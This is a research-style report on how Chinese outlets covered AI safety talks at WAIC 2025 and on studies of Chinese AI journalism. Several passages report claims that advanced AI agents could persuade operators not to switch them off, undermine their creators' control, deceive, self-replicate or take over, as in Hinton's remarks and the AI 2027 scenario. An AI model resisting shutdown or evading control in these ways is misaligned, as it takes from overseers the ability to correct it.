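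Hinton thought it unrealistic to switch the agent off, because a much more intelligent system would persuade its operators not to. People would be like three-year-olds dealing with adults. He then compared humanity to someone who keeps a tiger cub as a pet. The owner can either get rid of the cub or train it not to attack, but Hinton said people had no way to eliminate AI, which left only training.

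The argument depends on the agents being persuasive enough and on people giving them the chance to persuade. The comparison with children illustrates that claim but does not prove it. Two documents from the same week came closer to providing evidence. Scientists including Hinton signed the Shanghai Consensus, a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia released a risk framework covering dangers such as deception and self-replication. According to AI Safety in China, an accompanying technical report tested 18 models for signs that they had crossed the framework's warning lines.

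Hinton's proposal for cooperation followed from the need for training. He said that techniques for making an AI that does not want to take control might be "moderately independent" of those for making it smarter, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). In that case, a country could share its safety methods without losing its lead. He told Yicai that each country should do its own research on making AI beneficial and share the results with everyone. He thought governments would agree to this, despite their other disagreements, because none of them wants AI to take over.

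Hinton's idea depends heavily on what "moderately" means. According to Altman, alignment research had improved GPT-4's answers, and a model that does what its users want is also a better product. Governments might hold back a safety technique if it would also improve a rival's models. Zhou's 45-degree law also fits poorly with Hinton's idea, since it ties safety work to each advance in capability. Still, some results, such as a test for deception, should be fairly easy to share.

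Some of the coverage described this as Hinton's first speech in China. Song and Chen wrote that he had appeared in China to speak for the first time (首次现身演讲), and Liang, in *Geoffrey Hinton's first China visit*, called it his first trip to the country. AI Safety in China wrote that it "appears" to have been his first. The claim seems right for speeches in person, but he had already addressed a Chinese conference two years earlier, when he gave the closing talk at BAAI's safety forum. That talk must have been by video if he had not visited China before.

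### Russell and Yao

Yicai also interviewed Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao during the conference. Jin (2025), in *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI 'Arms Race' End, Safety First*, reported Russell's view that only AI people can control and trust has any value. Russell wanted companies to give up what he called the "arms race mentality", in which each tries to be first to build superintelligent machines. This points to a gap in Hinton's proposal, because a government may sincerely fear an AI takeover and still believe it is safest to build such machines first. Russell also warned of an investment bubble if AI failed to bring quick returns, and of unemployment among educated workers if it succeeded.

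Yao said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than he and others had expected. As a theorist, he was concerned about the lack of proof that AI is safe. He told Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, that the designer of a traditional algorithm can often prove that it will always give the right answer, but that nobody has comparable guarantees for modern AI. He still expected people to live better as long as safety governance was good, and thought Shanghai could become a world centre for such governance. In his 2023 dialogue with Russell, Yao had focused more on the people who own the machines.

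### The main stage and the parallel forums

At WAIC 2025, speakers raised safety on the main stage. Li Qiang said at the opening that humans should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. The three-hour safety plenary took place the same day. CGTN's *Live* (2025) streamed it under the theme "AI Development and Security", but Concordia's newsletter gives the theme as "Development and Safety".

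Some of the plenary's most specific news came from less famous people. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers released new voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 companies, up from 17. The revised text, released the same day Hinton warned about agents, dropped an earlier reference to them.

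Hinton alone gave journalists several possible headlines. He also held a public dialogue with Zhou at the science plenary, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). Zhang's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (2025) led with Hinton's remark there that current chatbots are conscious. His argument about control does not depend on that claim, because an agent can resist being switched off whether or not it feels anything.

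Famous names could also draw attention to a meeting outside the main programme. Huanqiu reported the outcome of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉* (Gu, 2025). The headline begins with Hinton and Yao, but it also includes the scientists' call for the alignment and human control of advanced AI.

None of these articles is about a parallel forum, but the sample is skewed because searching for Hinton, Russell and Yao mostly turns up articles about them. Concordia's newsletter is a fairer guide to how limited space affects coverage. Concordia counted 16 safety and governance forums among more than 100 smaller sessions and had organised one of them. It still devoted most of its review of the forums to the three flagship sessions and said it lacked room for the rest. If a specialist safety newsletter made that choice, the same choice by QbitAI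 or Xinzhiyuan would be weak evidence of their attitude to safety.

Synced's 2023 digest is the only evidence from the three outlets, and it suggests that a speaker's fame affected coverage more than the forum they spoke in. Altman, Hinton and Russell all spoke in the same safety forum, but Synced gave Russell far less space than the other two. This evidence is weak, because it comes from one article and Russell is also well known. Bengio would be a better test, because he spoke at Concordia's parallel forum in 2024 and gave a keynote in the main forum in 2025. If an outlet covered only the keynote, his fame could not explain the difference.

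## What systematic studies of Chinese AI coverage show

None of the studies found so far measures how Synced, QbitAI and Xinzhiyuan report conference talks. The closest examine Chinese news about ChatGPT, Chinese summaries of American essays on AI risk, and headlines on WeChat. The research on the summaries is the most useful here because it identifies Xinzhiyuan articles on AI safety, although those articles cover written texts, not talks.

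### Chinese news about ChatGPT

Chen, Chen and Lu (2025), in *Buzz Across Borders*, asked why ChatGPT became such big news in China, where access to it is restricted. They collected posts containing "ChatGPT" from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, for the year after its release on 30 November 2022. Media accounts wrote 30,061 of the posts and other users wrote 226,374. For comparison, they also collected 71,457 English-language news articles from around the world and 807,508 Facebook posts.

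They then tested whether activity elsewhere predicted the amount of Chinese news over the next five days. Their model can be written like this, with *k* running from 1 to 5:

ΔC(t) = a + Σₖ [ b₁ₖ ΔC(t − k) + b₂ₖ ΔG(t − k) + b₃ₖ ΔF(t − k) + b₄ₖ ΔW(t − k) ] + e(t)

C is the number of Chinese news posts on day *t*, G is global news, F is Facebook posts and W is other Weibo posts. Δ is the change from the day before, and *e* is what the model does not explain. If global news does not help predict Chinese news, all five of its coefficients, b₂₁ to b₂₅, should be zero. A Granger test measures how surprising the data would be in that case.

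Weibo users were the strongest predictor (p < 0.001), followed by Facebook (p = 0.013). Chen and colleagues also count global news as an influence, but that result is borderline, with p-values of 0.050 and 0.048 on two versions of the test. Moreover, a Granger test shows only that one series helps to forecast another. If English-language papers reported a Microsoft announcement a day before Chinese papers did, global news would "predict" Chinese news even if the Chinese journalists had read only Microsoft's press release. News from a conference in Beijing or Shanghai starts in China, so foreign coverage may matter less.

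To compare subjects, the researchers chose words typical of each topic, and software then sorted the articles.

| Topic | Chinese news | Global English-language news |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical and legal concerns | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Regulation | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| Finance | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| Education | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Chinese technology companies | 18.5% | 14.9% |
| US technology companies | 17.4% | 14.6% |

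All of these differences are statistically significant, but in a sample of more than 80,000 articles even a small difference would be. Chinese media wrote about concerns almost as often as the global media did. The "concerns" category is too broad to show how much either group wrote about alignment.

Chen and colleagues looked most closely at the two weeks from 27 January 2023, when Chinese coverage surged to 2,259 posts. Market-driven outlets led, with 80 posts from the financial news service Cailian Press, 64 from Sina Tech, 43 from IT Home and 40 from Forbes China. No party newspaper was among the ten most active accounts. Those four outlets together produced only about a tenth of the posts, so the rest must have come from many smaller contributors.

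The posts repeatedly named the same few companies and people, including OpenAI, Baidu, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that outlets copied each other's sources, but a post can mention Altman without using him as a source. Their evidence on presentation is stronger. Weibo hashtags are often as long as headlines, and outlets used one, "Microsoft officially integrates ChatGPT into Bing", 86 times. Three of the ten most reposted items, each from a different outlet, had the same meaning and the same video. Posts about Baidu's rival chatbot attracted readers by appealing to national pride.

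The four accounts that Chen and colleagues name do not include Synced, QbitAI or Xinzhiyuan. An outlet may also choose different stories for Weibo and WeChat. Their close analysis ends four months before Altman spoke at the BAAI Conference, but the full dataset runs to November 2023, so a researcher could search the days of the conference to see which accounts reported his speech and what they quoted.

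### Chinese articles on American essays about AI risk

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company and a Chinese one called DeepCent race to build superintelligence, and competition leads both countries to cut corners on safety. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other a small American committee brings it under control just in time.

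*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, examined nine Chinese items, most of them from the first few days after the report came out. The sample included one news article, one thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, two videos and five blog posts. Xinzhiyuan wrote the news article, which appeared on WeChat less than a day after the report's release, then on Sina Finance and the Shanghai news site The Paper. The sample included nothing from Synced or QbitAI.

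Xinzhiyuan's headline began "Doomsday Timeline is Here!" and said that superintelligent AI would take over the world in 2027, leaving people as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article's timeline ended in December 2027, with an AI consolidating its power and people having only a few months left to control their future. The article also quoted critics who thought the scenario unscientific, and reported Kokotajlo's earlier estimate of a 70% chance that AI would destroy humanity. The timeline left out everything about China, including the race between two countries that was a large part of the reason people might lose control of AI.

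The study found only one full Chinese translation of the scenario, which was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views. A Bilibili user also posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, but the excerpt ended before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment.

The researchers thought self-censorship was the likely reason for such cuts, but they could not tell whether Xinzhiyuan's writer, its editors, a publisher or the authorities were responsible. They warned readers "not to overinterpret this single case". They also suggested that changes in censorship might one day show how seriously the Chinese government takes superintelligence, and noted that the *AI 2027* website was still accessible in China. Readers on LessWrong said the site might be accessible only because the censors had not noticed it, since China's firewall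 blocks sites on a list and new ones can take months to be added.

A larger study a year later, Duff's *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), collected 61 mainland sources on *AI 2027* and three other essays about advanced AI. Duff, a British diplomat, did the study on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He found that 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Among sources on *AI 2027*, 60% mentioned it, compared with 18% of those on *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

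Duff considered Xinzhiyuan and Synced the best of the sources, and said that each has millions of followers. He quoted Xinzhiyuan's summary of Amodei's essay, published a day after the original. The summary compared the power of advanced AI to a sword of Damocles and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", even though his essay describes the Chinese Communist Party as a serious threat.

Duff's article is good evidence that Xinzhiyuan does not avoid the subject of loss of control. It is weaker evidence about Synced, because he gives no example of Synced's articles. He does not mention QbitAI. His sample contains only items that discuss the essays, so it cannot show how often an outlet ignored one. Essays are also easier to cover than talks, since the full text is online and a journalist does not need a recording or an interpreter.

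The two studies' findings on readership seem to conflict. The LessWrong study found little interest in most of its nine items, but Duff estimated that Chinese coverage of *AI 2027* had probably reached more than a million readers. He had a larger sample and another year of coverage to count.

### Clickbait on WeChat

A WeChat user who comes across an article sees only its title, a picture and sometimes one line of description, so publishers put a lot of effort into titles. In *Capturing Clicks*, Lu and Pan (2020) developed a way to measure how sensational these titles are and applied it to 197,303 titles from the official accounts of 213 Chinese city governments.

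They defined clickbait as a title that makes readers curious without satisfying them, and looked for nine signs of it:

- numbered lists
- vague general nouns
- pronouns such as "this" or "who"
- ellipses
- hyperbolic words
- slang
- stock phrases such as "must know"
- exclamation marks
- question marks

Software can find the punctuation, but people had to make judgments such as whether a number introduced a list. Five Chinese speakers coded a sample of 58,711 titles and agreed more than 80% of the time on every task.

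In this sample, 70% of government titles contained at least one sign of clickbait. Lu and Pan also compared government accounts with three popular non-government ones over three months in 2019, and found rates of 67% for the government accounts and 78% for the others, or 46% and 54% without counting punctuation. The three accounts belonged to an investment commentator, a health company and the magazine Lifeweek, so the 78% figure is not an estimate for the Chinese AI press.

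A hyperbolic word was associated with 8% more views and an exclamation mark with 7% more, after allowing for differences between cities. Pronouns and slang were associated with slightly fewer views.

Xinzhiyuan's headline on *AI 2027* counts as clickbait under this method because it has an exclamation mark, and coders would probably count "doomsday" as hyperbole. But the headline states the article's main claim, so it hardly fits Lu and Pan's own definition. Their method also does not measure whether an alarming headline is accurate. "AI could escape human control!" above a report of a talk by Geoffrey Hinton would count as clickbait even though it summarised him fairly.

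The method would work better as a comparison within one outlet. A researcher could collect every headline QbitAI published during a conference and check whether those on safety talks were more sensational than those on product launches. If both were equally sensational, the researcher could not infer anything about QbitAI's view of safety from the style.

### How Chinese journalists cover AI risk

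*Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (Zeng, Chan and Schäfer, 2022) is the main large study of AI coverage on WeChat. It compared AI articles on WeChat with those on the website of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. The researchers expected WeChat to challenge the official view, but the two were similar, and industry and political figures dominated both. If that was still true in 2019, academics who gave warnings at WAIC had to compete with companies and officials for space. However, the study ends before then and does not analyze conference reports separately.

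Chinese news media do report critically on AI. *Scrutinizing Algorithms* (2024) analyses 23 investigations they published between 2019 and 2023. One of the researchers wrote in Sixth Tone that AI had opened a space for critical journalism about work and private life, but that small budgets and a lack of talent limited it. According to another Sixth Tone article, Chinese media seldom follow regulation closely before an official decision. That would make forums on possible future rules, such as those at WAIC, unattractive to cover.

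For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists from various Chinese news organisations. They denied hyping AI and described their coverage as balanced and driven by events. Interviews alone could not show whether their published work matched this description. Kuai also summarises research which found that Chinese critics of AI usually blame platform companies and present the state as a responsible guardian.

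International comparisons find less emphasis on risk in Chinese coverage. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* found that British and American newspapers focused more on risks such as job losses than Chinese and Indian ones did. This finding may not apply to specialist WeChat accounts, or to coverage of alignment rather than job losses.

### Explanations for selective coverage

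An outlet might leave out part of a safety talk because of political caution, its readers' interests, a tight deadline, a copied source or a commercial relationship. Any of these could lead to the same short article, so telling them apart takes careful comparison.

Wallstreetcn shows the clearest sign of political caution. According to Duff, it published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Since it translated the rest, a lack of time or space does not explain the omission. Duff thinks individual writers and editors probably make most such cuts without state instructions.

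Synced cut Max Tegmark's remarks on human extinction from its report of his 2023 talk, along with those on the race, so caution is a weaker explanation for the cuts. Xinzhiyuan later put an AI takeover in a headline. A better test would use a set of talks that each contain a passage on China and an equally prominent one on danger in general. If an outlet repeatedly cut the passages on China but kept those on general danger, caution would be the most likely reason.

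State media may be a poor guide to how cautious the three outlets are. China Media Project describes a March 2025 speech at Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum in which Zhu Songchun, a leading AI scientist, called Chinese AI exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Tencent Technology, Caixin and The Paper reported the criticism, while Xinhua and People's Daily left it out. Just over two weeks later, a Peking University institute issued a "clarification" claiming that some media had misrepresented him. Zhu was criticising hype and did not discuss safety, but his case shows that commercially minded outlets sometimes report what party media omit.

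Readers' interests could also explain why these articles omit China. Duff suggests that readers care more about new technology than about geopolitics. But the Zhihu thread on *AI 2027* had more than 155,000 views, and many contributors discussed China, often complaining that the scenario was biased against it. So there was an audience for the subject, though an editor might still have cut it to avoid annoying readers. Lack of demand would be a poor explanation if view counts showed that an outlet's safety articles drew as many readers as its other conference reports, yet it still published few of them.

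A tight deadline could plausibly explain errors, and perhaps omissions. Xinzhiyuan had less than a day to cover a long document. Yet the blogger Liu Wei posted a long analysis dated the same day that covered the US-China race, including the theft of American models, so a same-day article could include this material. Comparing an outlet's same-day report of a talk with its later articles on it would be more informative. The later articles should often include what was cut in haste, but not what was cut deliberately.

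Copying is easier to trace, because outlets that share a source tend to share its mistakes. Several of the Chinese items on *AI 2027* gave its length as 76 pages instead of 71. Similarly, if QbitAI or Xinzhiyuan also made the "API governance" error in Synced's 2023 digest, they probably used the same faulty text. Publication times and matching phrases would be needed to show whether one outlet had copied another or both had used the conference's captions.

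Commercial ties are the hardest to test because contracts are rarely public. Synced helped run a prize at WAIC in 2025, so a researcher could compare its reports with those of an outlet that had no role there. A partner might give more space to the organisers' announcements and less to speakers who criticised them, but this difference might also come from Synced's greater interest in research. A stronger test would be whether an outlet's coverage of similar speakers changed after it became a partner.
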